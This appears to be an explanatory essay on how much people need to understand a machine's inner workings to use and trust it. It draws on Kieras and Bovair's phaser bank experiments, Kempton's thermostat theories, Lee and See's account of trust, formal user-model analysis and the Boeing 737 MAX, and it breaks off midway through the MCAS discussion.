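# What people must understand about a machine's inner workings to work with it and trust it

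## What mental models and trust are, and what the question is

People who operate, supervise or work beside machines form beliefs about how those machines work, what they can do and what they will do next. Psychologists and engineers have studied these beliefs for decades, first with control panels and aircraft and more recently with robots and AI systems, and they disagree about how much a person has to understand of how a machine really works. *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983) describes two strong, opposing intuitions. One is that knowing how a device works must be very useful to anyone who uses it. The other is that this knowledge can hardly matter, since almost everybody can use the telephone, and with a little instruction can dial an overseas call, while very few people know how the telephone system works.

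Industry seemed to side with the second intuition. Some large makers of word processors had left the machine's workings out of their manuals, and many customers learned to use the machines in a reasonable time. But many of the errors those customers made seemed to come from not knowing how the machines worked. People also guess how familiar devices work when nobody explains them, and a bad enough guess would presumably lead them to operate a device badly. Kieras and Bovair called a person's knowledge of a machine's internal mechanisms a device model. They proposed that this knowledge helps only when a person can infer from it what to do, and they tested the idea on a small control panel.

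### Mental models

A device model is one kind of mental model. A mental model is what a person believes about a system and uses to explain it, predict it and decide how to act on it. The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave an early and influential statement of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He broke prediction into three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. In this way an engineer can know, before anyone builds a bridge, that it will bear a train.

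Craik pointed out that some machines already did the same. Kelvin's tide predictor, an assembly of pulleys on levers, combines oscillations of several frequencies into one that follows the height of the tide at a given place. It shares a "relation-structure" with the tide, meaning that it works in the same way "in the aspects under consideration at any moment", even though it looks nothing like the sea. Craik hypothesized that the brain does something similar, and that an organism with a "small-scale model" of the world in its head can try out actions there before risking them. Such a model has to match its object only in the respects that affect the prediction. Craik noted that it will also break down somewhere, because it is a different thing from what it imitates.

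In *Some Observations on Mental Models*, Norman (1983) described the models people form of ordinary devices. He watched experienced users solve arithmetic problems on hand-held calculators while they thought aloud. Their models were incomplete and unstable. They forgot details and confused one calculator with another. They pressed the clear button several times before each problem, even on calculators that did not need clearing, and some of them called their own extra key presses superstition. Norman thought such habits were sensible, because an extra press takes almost no effort and lets a person use the same rule on every calculator they are likely to meet. He concluded that mental models usually lack technical accuracy, but "they must be functional". He distinguished them from conceptual models, the accurate and complete descriptions that designers and teachers draw up.

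Some writers use "mental model" more narrowly. *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, a 1987 report from the US National Academies, reserves the term for knowledge of a system's components and how they affect one another, detailed enough that a person can mentally test an action before taking it. The report excludes knowledge of what the system is for, which it considers shallow and of little help to performance. Others dispute that view, and the narrow definition assumes it, so the wider definition is the safer starting point.

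### A wrong model in use

The home thermostat is the standard example of a device that some people operate with a false mental model. *Two Theories of Home Heat Control* (Kempton, 1986) describes two folk theories drawn from interviews with Michigan residents. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature, turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and turns it off when the room is warm enough. The furnace runs at one speed, so a higher setting makes it run longer but not harder. Heating engineers consider this theory simplified but essentially correct. In the valve theory, which is wrong, the dial works like the knob of a gas burner, and a higher setting sends out more heat per minute.

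Someone who comes home to a cold house has reason to set the dial differently depending on which theory they hold. Kempton's clearest valve theorist, a well-educated man in his thirties called Bill, compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. He might turn it up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, then turn it down after a while. Someone who holds the feedback theory has no reason to set the dial above the temperature they want. Bill also believed it was up to the person at the dial to keep the house at an even temperature, by balancing the heat coming in against the heat leaking out. Someone who believes that has reason to adjust the dial often.

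Kempton found patterns that fit both theories in automatic records of thermostat settings from New Jersey townhouses. In one house the setting changed at about 8 in the morning, at noon and in the early evening. In another it changed at least hourly whenever anyone seemed to be awake, and over two years it ranged from 61 to 85 °F. Linking these records to the theories is a guess, since Kempton could not interview the occupants, and he acknowledged that a household quarrel over the right temperature could produce the same pattern. Even Bill did not always act on his theory, sometimes leaving the dial alone because he thought turning it up was sinful. Some people hardly act on any theory. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial*, a later study of Kempton's ideas, examined twelve months of radiator settings from 47 flats and found that 24.5% of households rarely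 or never touched the controls.

Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. He based this on small samples, including 12 people he interviewed closely, of whom 2 described the full theory and at least 3 more described part of it.

Kempton's more surprising finding was that the valve theory, though wrong, serves people well. It predicts that a lower setting burns less fuel, which is true, although the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its walls. One informant's husband held the feedback theory and concluded that turning the heating down at night saved nothing, because the furnace would burn at least as much fuel warming the house back up. He was right about how the thermostat works but had no theory of heat loss. The valve theory does make extra work for people who hold it, and they waste fuel when they forget to turn the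 dial back down. But Kempton feared that converting everyone to the simple feedback theory could waste far more energy, by removing their reason to turn the heating down at night. A more accurate model of the mechanism can therefore lead to worse decisions.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People have to decide whether to rely on a machine even when their mental model of it is poor. To study that decision, most researchers start from the definitions of trust and reliance in Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004). Trust is the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is acting on what the machine says or does. Other writers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See called it an attitude because many things besides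 trust affect what a person does. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because there isn't time to engage it. An experimenter who counts how often people follow a machine's advice is therefore measuring reliance, and can only infer trust.

Lee and See opened their review with cases of people trusting automation too much and too little. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Overtrust is trust that exceeds what the machine can do, distrust is trust that falls short of it, and calibrated trust matches how dependable the machine is in each situation.

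An example shows the harm each error can do. Suppose a factory inspector checks parts for defects and judges 80 out of 100 correctly without help, and a machine also classifies every part as defective or not.

- The machine gets 70 out of 100 right, but the inspector thinks it gets 95 and accepts every verdict. This is overtrust, and it produces 30 errors where the inspector alone would have made 20.
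- The machine gets 95 out of 100 right, but the inspector thinks it gets 70 and ignores it. This is under-trust, and it produces 20 errors where the machine would have made 5.

Trust that matches a machine's average accuracy can still be misplaced in particular cases. Suppose the better machine is right about all 90 metal parts in a batch but only 5 of the 10 plastic ones. An inspector who knows only that it is right about 95 of the 100 parts will accept all its judgments and end with 5 errors. An inspector who knows that the machine does badly on plastic, and who judges plastic as accurately as metal, can take over those 10 parts and expect 2 errors. Lee and See call this finer match specificity, meaning that trust attaches to a particular function of the machine or a particular moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

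Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in a machine. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable and capable it is. Process is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. People also reason from one basis to another, for instance from a long good record to a sound mechanism. Trust can be quite stable when it has several bases, but is easily lost when it has only one. In studies of relations between people, trust that rested on an understanding of the other's motives was less fragile than trust that rested on their record alone. Lee and See extend this finding to automation by treating the designer's intent as the motive, which is a plausible inference but goes beyond what those studies covered.

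They also hold that trust matters most when the machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely. On that view, trust partly substitutes for a device model, but people still need some kind of information to calibrate their trust.

### Four kinds of knowledge

That information comes in four kinds, and a person can have any of them without the others. Home heating again supplies the examples.

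- The machine's structure is its internal parts and how they connect. In the thermostat, a temperature-activated switch controls the furnace.
- Its present state is what it is doing now: the furnace is running, and the dial stands at 65.
- Its record of success and failure shows where it does the job and where it does not. A heating system may keep the living room at the set temperature and leave outlying rooms cold in hard weather.
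- Its aim is the result it works towards, in this case a room at the temperature on the dial.

Structure roughly matches what Lee and See call process, success and failure match performance, and aim matches purpose. Their scheme has no separate basis for present state, though that can be the only thing people need to know. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* could have taken over if they had known that the navigation had failed, whether or not they knew how it worked.

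For most of the history of machines, somebody had the first kind of knowledge. The engineers who designed a thermostat chose its parts and could explain them. A learned system's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules its makers wrote. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength, or weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. The patterns the network responds to emerge from those adjustments, and no programmer specifies them. In an image model, early layers may detect edges and deeper ones faces. The developers can read off every weight but cannot tell from a list of them how the network reaches an answer. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the inner workings of leading AI models "remain poorly understood". Knowledge of success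 and failure is also hard to get, because a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or its risks in the world.

Holstein and Satzger (2025), in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that older decision-support software encoded rules from the user's own field, so a person who knew the field already had a fair model of the software. Knowing the field no longer provides such a model when the software is a neural network. The user needs a model of how the system processes information, and another of which tasks the person does better and which the machine does better. Their argument is theoretical, and they offer it for others to test.

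Many people picture learned systems as older kinds of machine. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) describes a nationally weighted poll of 2,301 American adults, which the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research conducted in August 2025. Asked how a tool like ChatGPT answers a question, 45% thought that it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Someone who thinks the answers come from a database has little reason to expect invented ones, which current systems sometimes give. As Kempton's valve theorists showed, a mistaken belief isn't always harmful, and the harm from this one depends on what people use the answers for.

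The question, then, is which of the four kinds of knowledge a person needs for the joint work to go well and for trust to match what the machine deserves, and how closely that knowledge has to follow the machine's real internal structure. There are six main answers:

- People need to know how the machine works inside, so that they can work out what to do when the procedure they learned no longer fits.
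- A simplified model is enough, however little it resembles the mechanism, if it is correct for the task.
- People need to know where the machine fails, so that they can step in there and leave it alone elsewhere.
- People should understand the machine by its goals, and predict its behaviour from what it is trying to achieve.
- People and machines need models of each other, because members of a team coordinate through what each expects the others to do.
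- Most people can rely on tests and inspections that others carry out, as passengers do when they board an aircraft.

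## The view that people need to know how the machine works inside

Someone who has learned to use a machine as a list of steps can do whatever the list covers, but they can't work out what to do if a part breaks or they want a result that isn't on the list. Someone who knows what the parts are and how they connect can work out which steps are still possible. The case for teaching people this knowledge, called a device model, rests on that difference. Its supporters can accept that most people use most machines without a device model, because the steps are usually enough.

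*Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction* describes people who know only the steps for using a system. To print a file, many users of the Michigan Terminal System, an early operating system, memorised two lines of near-nonsense and changed only the file name. Others kept cheat sheets or stuck notes to the side of the screen. More skilled users know several methods for the same task and have rules for choosing between them. They might search for a word to reach a distant line of a manuscript but press the cursor key to reach a nearby one. According to the report, knowledge of how the system works allows a user to put together actions for a new task and to explain why an action produces its result.

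To test that claim, an experimenter needs two groups of people who differ in what they know about the inside of a machine and in as little else as possible. Kieras and Bovair created such groups by inventing a machine.

### The phaser bank experiment

Their control panel had a power switch, a selector knob with three positions, two push buttons and four indicator lights. The user's goal was to make one of the lights flash. Behind the panel was only a laboratory computer, which determined how the lights responded.

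Kieras and Bovair told half of the 40 participants that the panel controlled the "phaser bank", a fictional energy weapon on the starship in the television series *Star Trek*. They taught this model group how it worked, using a written description and a block diagram:

- The power switch lets energy flow from the ship into a booster, which raises it to a higher level.
- The booster feeds two stores of energy, the main and secondary accumulators.
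- The selector connects one accumulator to the phaser bank, and that accumulator's own button fires it.
- Three of the lights show whether the ship's power, the booster and the main accumulator are working. The fourth flashes when the phasers fire. The secondary accumulator has no light.

The model group had to answer every question correctly in a quiz on this material before they could go on. The other 20 people, the rote group, did not learn the material. Both groups then received identical training in ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In some malfunctions, the user could still make the light flash by switching to the other accumulator. In the rest, the right response was to report a failure and shut the panel down. People practised each procedure until they performed it correctly three times in a row.

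Kieras and Bovair deliberately made four of the procedures inefficient. In one, people had to go through the whole normal sequence with the main accumulator and try the secondary one only if nothing flashed. Anyone who understood the lights could skip steps. If the booster's light comes on but the main accumulator's light stays dark, the booster is sending out power and the main accumulator must have failed, so the user can go straight to the secondary one.

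The model group took an average of 194 seconds to learn a procedure, 28% less than the rote group's 270. Everyone then took three memory tests, two on the same day and one a week later. Across these tests, the model group carried out a correct procedure in 80% of trials and the rote group in 67%. Shortcuts were possible in a quarter of the trials. The model group took one in 10% of all trials, or two-fifths of its opportunities, and the rote group took one in 2% of all trials.

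The second test is the most informative because it gave people a new goal, which was to simplify the procedures if they could. The model group stayed at about 80% correct, while the rote group fell from 70% to 60%, apparently because trying to find shortcuts confused them.

Although the model group did better in training on average, the two groups differed significantly on only three of the ten procedures. One was the first procedure they learned. The other two introduced the idea that one accumulator could fail and the user could switch to the other. On these, the rote group needed 390 and 380 seconds, while the model group needed 183 and 137. So the device model helped people most when the machine was new to them and when the normal routine stopped working, much as its supporters would expect.

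### What the device model cost

Learning the device model took people 1,141 seconds on average and then saved them about 760 seconds over the ten procedures. Someone who only wanted to finish the training would have done so sooner by rote. In a later summary, *The Role of Prior Knowledge in Operating Equipment From Written Instructions*, Kieras (1985) called the two times "roughly the same". That understates the difference, but he also pointed out that nobody had tried to make the teaching material efficient.

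If the lesson continued to save 76 seconds per procedure, the time saved would equal the time spent on the lesson after about 15 procedures. After training, the model group carried out the procedures they had learned in 16.8 seconds on average, against 20.1 for the rote group. A week later they were still correct more often, though the gap had narrowed to 78% against 71%.

The model group more often gave up without pressing the firing button, having wrongly concluded that the device could not work. This made up 28% of their errors and 5% of the rote group's, or roughly 49 cases against 15, even though the rote group made more errors overall. A likely reason is that people reasoning from the lights can decide against pressing the button, which people following a memorised sequence press because it comes next. Kieras and Bovair accepted that a device model can make some parts of performance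 worse. They also took the different pattern of errors as evidence that the model group had not simply been more motivated.

Not everyone who had a device model used it, either. In one malfunction, the phaser bank was broken but the light for the main accumulator was on, which meant that accumulator was working. If the phasers still did not fire, the fault had to be in the phaser bank, so trying the other accumulator could not help. About 80% of the model group tried it anyway, compared with 90% of the rote group. People in both groups seemed to have reduced the malfunction procedures to a habit of trying both accumulators before giving up.

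### Working out what to do without instructions

Kieras and Bovair thought the device model had helped because people could infer the procedures from it, and so could rebuild a step they had forgotten. If so, people who knew the device model should be able to operate the device without being taught the procedures. In a second experiment, ten students had to work out how to make the light flash, thinking aloud as they did so. Five of them had learned the device model first.

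Those five began with the main accumulator, which takes at least 7 actions to fire, and they needed 7.4 on average. Four of the other five began with the secondary accumulator, which takes only 5, and needed 26. The experimenters then introduced the eight malfunctions. On the first pass through them, the rote group tried an average of 23.1 actions per malfunction and the model group 9.2. On its third pass, the rote group averaged 8.2, about the same as the model group on its second.

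People therefore eventually found equally good procedures by trial and error. On a small panel where a wrong move does no harm, the only drawback was the time and effort it took. The argument for a device model is stronger for machines where a wrong move can break something or hurt someone, because people can't safely experiment on them.

In the recordings, people in the model group explained their actions by what the parts were doing. One of them wasted two actions on a reasonable question, whether the accumulators still held a charge with the power off. People in the rote group worked from left to right or tried every combination. Over the first two passes, half of their button presses made no sense given how the machine worked, such as pressing the button for one accumulator while the selector was set to the other, compared with 11% in the model group.

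The two groups also judged the machine differently. All five people in the rote group said at some point that the device was random or unreliable, and three suspected the experimenters of tricking them. Only two people in the model group called it unreliable and none suspected a trick, although the device followed the same rules for everyone. When it failed, people in the model group could blame a particular part, while the others tended to see the whole device as erratic. This contrast fits what Lee and See call specificity, which is trust in one function of a machine rather than in all of it. But the groups were tiny and nobody measured trust, so the result is only suggestive. Kieras later speculated that much of what people call computer anxiety comes from being unable to explain or predict what a system does.

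### Which knowledge did the work

The phaser lesson included an entertaining story, some invented physics, reasons why each part was there, and a map of how the parts and controls connected. *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) reports a third experiment that separated the map from the rest. Thirty people in four groups had to work out how to operate the panel in ten situations.

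| What people learned beforehand | Average number of actions tried |
|---|---|
| The story and the map | 6.3 |
| The map only | 6.3 |
| The story only | 17.7 |
| Neither | 24.3 |

People who got only the map learned that power ran from a "buffer" to two "activators" and on to a "pulser", and which control governed each path. Nobody told them what these parts did or why the machine had them, yet they performed as well as people who had the full lesson. People who got only the story read about matter and antimatter and saw a diagram that left out the controls. They appeared to do better than people who learned nothing, but the story had no statistically significant effect. Those two groups had only five people each, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

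Kieras also wrote a computer program to show that the map was enough. The program held the block diagram as a list of connections and had about 50 if-then rules. It used the rules to look for a path that would carry power from the source to the phaser bank, list the control settings that would open it, and apply them. If the light did not flash, the program used the indicators to locate the fault and then looked for another path. The program's pattern of inferences accounted for a reasonable part of the variation in how long people took on each action, which suggests that people reasoned in a similar way.

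Kieras and Bovair concluded that what a user knows about the inside of a machine needs to be relevant far more than it needs to be deep. It can be "very superficial and incomplete", so long as the user can infer from it what to do. They expected this knowledge to be useful only when someone is learning an unfamiliar device, dealing with a fault, pursuing a new goal, looking for a better procedure or coming back after a long gap. Even experts may seldom use it, because they have practised procedures for almost everything that happens. Some machines may also be so complicated that learning how they work isn't worth the trouble, and a person who learns this wrongly may do worse than someone who never tried.

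Kieras turned this into two conditions. The knowledge must be specific enough for the user to infer the exact steps, and the user must gain something by inferring them instead of memorising them. He used these conditions to explain why earlier attempts to show a benefit for users of text editors had almost all failed. He thought the material in those studies was probably too general. Many text editor commands also can't be inferred. Knowing how word processors work won't help someone infer that typing "EUN" closes the program, because a programmer chose those letters arbitrarily. The explanation is sensible, but Kieras arrived at it after the failures and did not test it on text editors.

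Electronics repair also shows that how much a person needs to know about a machine's inner workings depends on the task. Kieras cited a report that standard training in electronics theory was of little or no value for finding faults in complex equipment. Repairing such equipment often means following the power or the signal from one module to the next, finding the one that doesn't work and replacing it, which doesn't require Ohm's law. The theory starts to matter when someone has to find the faulty component inside a module.

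General knowledge can even get in the way. In another study that Kieras summarised, people with years of experience in electronics operated a range of devices about a third faster than novices, and could work some unfamiliar ones without instructions. But when they could choose how much detail to see in the instructions, many of these experts tried to run an unfamiliar laboratory stimulator after reading only what the task was. They knew how such equipment usually works but not how this device was laid out, so they plugged a lamp into the wrong socket and spent a long time trying to make it work.

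### Users of language models

A chatbot is a harder case than a control panel. Its central part is a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text. Knowledge of the network's weights fails Kieras's first condition, since nobody can infer from them what to type. But a chatbot has other parts, and a person can learn what they are and how they connect. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) proposes a simple account of these parts.

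In that account, the network receives text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software selects one by a rule that may involve chance, and repeats the process. Training ends before anyone uses the product, and conversations do not change the network's weights. The company that runs the product adds standing instructions, filters, tools such as search, and sometimes a store of saved information. The software combines the user's message, the conversation so far and anything it has retrieved into a single input. If the network outputs a request to use a tool, the software adds the tool's result to the input.

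Lin draws four distinctions from this. The task used to train a network, predicting the next token, differs from what the finished product can do. The range of answers a network could produce differs from the one answer the user sees. Information may be in the weights, the current input or an outside store. Being good at a task differs from being an agent with beliefs and desires. Lin argues that six common beliefs about language models come from blurring these distinctions.

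| Common belief | Lin's correction |
|---|---|
| They are just autocomplete. | Training to predict the next token does not settle what a product with tools can do. |
| They give the average of the internet. | Bland answers are partly a product choice, and different prompts and settings can change them. |
| They only repeat their training data. | They sometimes reproduce text word for word, but they also recombine what they learned. |
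| They remember everything about the user, or nothing. | The weights stay fixed and the current input has limited room, but the product may store information separately. |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core. | It changes the same weights that hold the network's knowledge and skills. |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing. | They can do many tasks well without having a human-like mind. |

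The correction about memory is the most like the map of the phaser bank, because it lets a user infer what to do from where information is kept, without knowing how the network computes an answer. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot she is allergic to nuts, and a week later starts a new conversation to ask for a recipe. If she thinks the chatbot learns from everything people type, she may not mention the allergy again. If she knows that a new conversation starts with an empty input unless the product has saved something, she will check what it has saved or repeat herself. The correction about safety training matters to people who build or regulate these products, but it hardly affects what she should type.

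A user would learn less from even a perfect map of a chatbot than from the map of the phaser bank. The panel always responded the same way when its settings and the condition of its parts were the same, so a person could infer the exact steps that would work. A chatbot may answer the same question differently at different times. A user who knows how the product is put together can work out whether it had access to a particular document, but not whether it summarised that document correctly.

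Many users lack even this simple knowledge, as the American poll about ChatGPT showed. Studies that Lin cites found that users confuse generating an answer with searching for one, and misunderstand what a chatbot's different kinds of memory keep and reuse. Kieras found similar gaps in the 1980s after asking students to describe everyday electronic devices from memory. The students largely agreed on what each device was for and how to operate it, but their accounts of how it worked inside were patchy and inconsistent, especially for complicated devices such as televisions.

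People's beliefs about chatbots seem to affect how they use them. Lin cites focus groups in which people's informal theories shaped how they dealt with chatbots, and other studies in which human-like interface features changed users' judgments of accuracy and risk. None of these findings shows that teaching people how a chatbot works improves their results. Showing that would take an experiment like Kieras and Bovair's, in which two groups receive the same practice, only one learns how the product is built, and both then face failures and goals that the practice did not cover.

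Lin applies the account to academic publishers' policies, and one example shows why its benefit is uncertain. The American Psychological Association warns authors that the organisation running an AI tool "will likely have access" to whatever they enter. Lin objects that the warning doesn't distinguish between the several places where the information might be stored, each with its own rules about who can see it and how long it stays there. This is a fair criticism of the wording, but an author who reads the warning and keeps a confidential manuscript out of the chatbot has done the right thing without knowing where anything is stored. The fuller account would help an author who wants to do something the warning doesn't cover, such as finding a product that is safe to use with the manuscript.

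## The view that a simplified model is enough if it is correct for the task

Michael Heymann, a computer scientist at the Technion in Israel, and Asaf Degani, a researcher at NASA, analysed an airliner's autopilot that could respond in two ways when the pilot entered a new altitude during a climb. The aircraft might start to descend, or it might keep climbing with no altitude at which it would stop. The outcome depended on a value inside the autopilot that no display showed, so a pilot who read every instrument correctly still could not tell what the aircraft would do.

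That pilot needed one more piece of information and could have ignored nearly everything else about the autopilot. Heymann and Degani point out in *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* that every interface leaves out most of what happens inside the machine, because a complete display would be huge and the manual unmanageable. The danger is that designers leave out something the user needs. When the paper was written, designers decided what to leave out by intuition and then looked for mistakes in costly simulations and tests. Heymann and Degani argue that engineers can instead compute what is safe to hide, given a description of the machine and of the user's task.

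On this view, people need a correct user model of a machine, which is the simplified description of its states and transitions that the display and manual give them. They don't need to know what the machine's parts are or how they connect. Kempton's valve theory of the thermostat was also a simplification that often served people well, but nobody had checked when it would fail. Heymann and Degani want proof, before anyone uses the machine, that no sequence of events will mislead a person who follows the user model.

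### How a user model can be wrong

The method describes a machine as a set of states and the events that move it from one state to another. The user triggers some of these events, and the machine or its surroundings trigger the rest. The method groups the states into modes that the user must be able to tell apart to do the task. Typically the user has to know the machine's current mode and the mode it will enter next, but not its exact state within a mode.

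An interface can treat an event in three ways. It can show the event individually, leave it out, or use one signal for several events, as a single warning lamp in a car may stand for many different engine faults. To check a user model, Heymann and Degani run it alongside the model of the machine, starting both from the beginning. The machine responds to every event, while the user model responds only to what the interface shows. They then look through all the combinations of machine state and user-model state that can arise, for three kinds of fault:

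- In an error state, the user model shows one mode while the machine is in another.
- In a restricting state, the user can trigger a mode change that is missing from the user model, and so may trigger it without knowing.
- In an augmenting state, the user model includes a mode change that the machine can't make at that moment, so the user expects an action to work and it doesn't.

Their report also describes a blocking state, in which the machine changes by itself and the interface signals the change, but the user model has no matching transition.

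*A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) defines mode confusion as a situation in which a machine's actual mode differs from the one the operator expects. This confusion can lead the operator to do serious harm. Combéfis gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that could produce two kinds of beam, one of which was safe only with a spreader in place. Between 1985 and 1987, internal events that the operators could not see led the machine to give some patients lethal doses. Combéfis attributes such accidents to a fault in how the operator and the machine interact, rather than to either one alone.

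### A transmission with eight states

Heymann and Degani work through their method on a simplified vehicle transmission. The driver pushes a lever up for a higher speed range and down for a lower one. The three ranges, Low, Medium and High, are the modes the driver has to know. Within each range, the transmission shifts by itself between torque levels, depending on the torque, the throttle and the speeds of the engine and the vehicle. Low has three levels, Medium has two and High has three, so the machine has eight states. It starts in low-1.

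The obvious display, which shows only the three modes, doesn't let the driver predict the result of every push of the lever. It leaves out the torque level because the driver neither chooses it nor needs it for its own sake. But pushing up from Low leads to Medium if the transmission is in low-1 or low-2, and to High if it is in low-3, and the display shows only "Low" in all three cases. The other pushes are predictable. From Medium, pushing up always leads to High and pushing down to Low, and from High, pushing down always leads to Medium. The autopilot had the same flaw, a hidden value that changed the result of an ordinary command.

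A designer might try to repair the display by splitting Low in two. In "Low A", pushing the lever up should lead to Medium, and in "Low B" it should lead to High. The interface now signals the automatic shifts as well. An automatic up-shift changes the display from Low A to Low B, and an automatic down-shift changes it back. This looks sensible, but it goes wrong almost immediately:

1. The machine starts in low-1, and the display shows Low A.
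2. The transmission shifts up automatically. The machine is now in low-2, and the display shows Low B.
3. The driver pushes the lever up, expecting High. The machine enters medium-1, while the user model moves to High.

The combination "medium-1, High" is an error state. Leaving the display at Low A after an up-shift only postpones the problem. A second up-shift takes the machine to low-3, where pushing the lever leads to High, but the display still indicates that it leads to Medium. The interface receives the same signal for both up-shifts, so a display with only two Low states can't change for one and not the other.

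### Working out what to hide

Instead of guessing at another repair, Heymann and Degani compute which states the user never needs to tell apart. Two states can share an entry in the user model if they meet three conditions:

- They belong to the same mode.
- The same user actions are available in both.
- Any event that can happen in both leads either to the same state or to two states that can themselves share an entry.

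Because of the last condition, the answer for one pair depends on the answers for others, so the procedure works by elimination. It lists every pair of states, removes those that clearly fail, and then removes any pair that an event can turn into one already removed. It repeats this last step until a pass removes nothing more. The transmission's eight states form 28 pairs.

| Pairs of states | Number of pairs | Can they share an entry? |
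|---|---|---|
| Any two states in different modes | 21 | No, because the driver must know the mode |
| low-1 and low-3; low-2 and low-3 | 2 | No, because pushing the lever up leads to Medium from one and High from the other |
| low-1 and low-2 | 1 | No, because an automatic up-shift turns them into low-2 and low-3 |
| medium-1 and medium-2; high-1 and high-2; high-1 and high-3; high-2 and high-3 | 4 | Yes |

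Low-1 and low-2 show why the split display failed. Pushing the lever up leads to Medium from both, so they look interchangeable. But one automatic up-shift takes the machine from low-1 to low-2, or from low-2 to low-3, and low-2 and low-3 respond differently to the lever.

The four surviving pairs combine the two Medium states into one and the three High states into another. The three Low states stay separate. The resulting user model has five states instead of eight, and a driver who follows it can always predict the next mode.

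The task description did not include torque, but the driver has to keep track of the torque level in Low and can ignore it everywhere else. A designer who asked only whether torque matters to drivers would probably have shown every torque level or none.

The result also depends on what the interface can detect and on the task. If the two up-shifts within Low had separate signals, the display with Low A and Low B would work and the driver would need only four states. Someone who wanted to know the torque level in High, perhaps to save fuel, would need the High states kept separate, and the engineers would have to work through the pairs again.

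### The smallest model that gives full control

Sébastien Combéfis, Charles Pecheur and their colleagues at the Université catholique de Louvain, some of them working with researchers at NASA, developed this approach further. Combéfis separates commands, which the person gives, from observations, which the machine produces and the person perceives. A ringing alarm is an observation, for example. In his definition, a model gives a person full control if it meets two conditions after every sequence of commands and observations that can occur:

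- The commands in the model are exactly those the machine will accept, or C(model) = C(machine).
- The observations in the model include all those the machine can produce, or O(machine) ⊆ O(model).

The model may therefore include observations that never happen, but it must include every command that works and no others. A person who expects an alarm that never sounds can still operate the machine, but one who presses a button that does nothing, or doesn't know about a button that works, has lost some control over it.

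A model can be much smaller if it allows extra observations. In one of Combéfis's examples, a hidden internal change affects which of two signals the machine can produce. A person who is ready for either signal at any time needs a model with only one state. That model is enough to control the machine but not to predict which signal will come. Full control therefore requires less of the user than Heymann and Degani's task, in which the user must know the next mode. When modes matter, Combéfis also requires the model to preserve them.

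A good display also reduces what people have to remember. One of Combéfis's examples is a countdown timer with six internal states. The user sets the count to 0, 1 or 2, starts the timer and waits for a ring. Because the display always shows the count, the user's model needs only two states, one for setting the timer and one for running it, along with rules such as "start works if the display shows 1 or 2". In this version the ring is a single event, so a user who misses it can't tell whether the timer is still about to ring or has already finished. If the display shows that the alarm is on for as long as it lasts, the user can check.

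Some machines have no full-control model. The transmission is one of them if the interface hides every automatic shift. After the driver pushes the lever up from Low, the machine may be in Medium, where the driver can push the lever up again, or in High, where the driver can't. The driver can't learn from any manual which commands are available, so the engineers have to change the machine or show the driver more of its state.

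Combéfis gives three algorithms for finding the full-control model with the fewest states. One sorts sequences of events into those the model must contain, those it may contain and those it must exclude. Another merges similar states, much as Heymann and Degani do. The third learns the model gradually, by trying sequences on the system and revising the model when the two disagree. *Learning system abstractions for human operators* (Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and colleagues, 2011) compared learning with merging on a number of examples and found that neither was clearly better. The learning method could handle more kinds of system, though, and when no full-control model existed, it produced a counterexample that the engineers could use to find the cause. The smallest model isn't always unique, so two manuals could describe the same machine differently and both be correct and as short as possible.

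Full control covers every command in every situation, which is often more than a person needs, since most people use only a few of a machine's functions. Combéfis acknowledges that a weaker standard, which lets the operator not know some commands, would also be sensible. For large systems, *Tasks Decomposition of System Models for Human-Machine Interaction Analysis* (Maudoux, Combéfis and Pecheur, 2015) proposes dividing a full-control model into smaller tasks. One person can learn these in sequence and control more of the system each time, or several operators can divide them if the whole is too much for one.

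All these results concern models on paper. Combéfis calls the computed model a kind of "perfect mental model" and distinguishes it from the changing one in a real user's mind. Heymann and Degani likewise set aside the layout of the display and the limits of human attention and memory. Their proof therefore shows that the user has been given enough information, but not that the user will learn it, remember it or notice a change on the display. For example, most of the people who had learned how the phaser bank worked still failed to use that knowledge in one of the malfunctions. A correct user model is necessary for reliable operation, but it does not ensure that people will act on it.

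### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer leaves an automatic function out of the pilots' user model. Its engines were larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). In manual flight with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

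Boeing did not describe MCAS in the pilots' manual. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the aircraft (2020), Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration in March 2016 for permission to leave it out, and the regulator agreed. Boeing's reasoning resembled the argument for a simplified model. The company expected MCAS to operate only far outside normal flight. Boeing also expected that if MCAS malfunctioned, pilots would see the stabiliser moving when it shouldn't and, without needing to know the cause, follow a procedure they already knew for switching off the motor that moved it.

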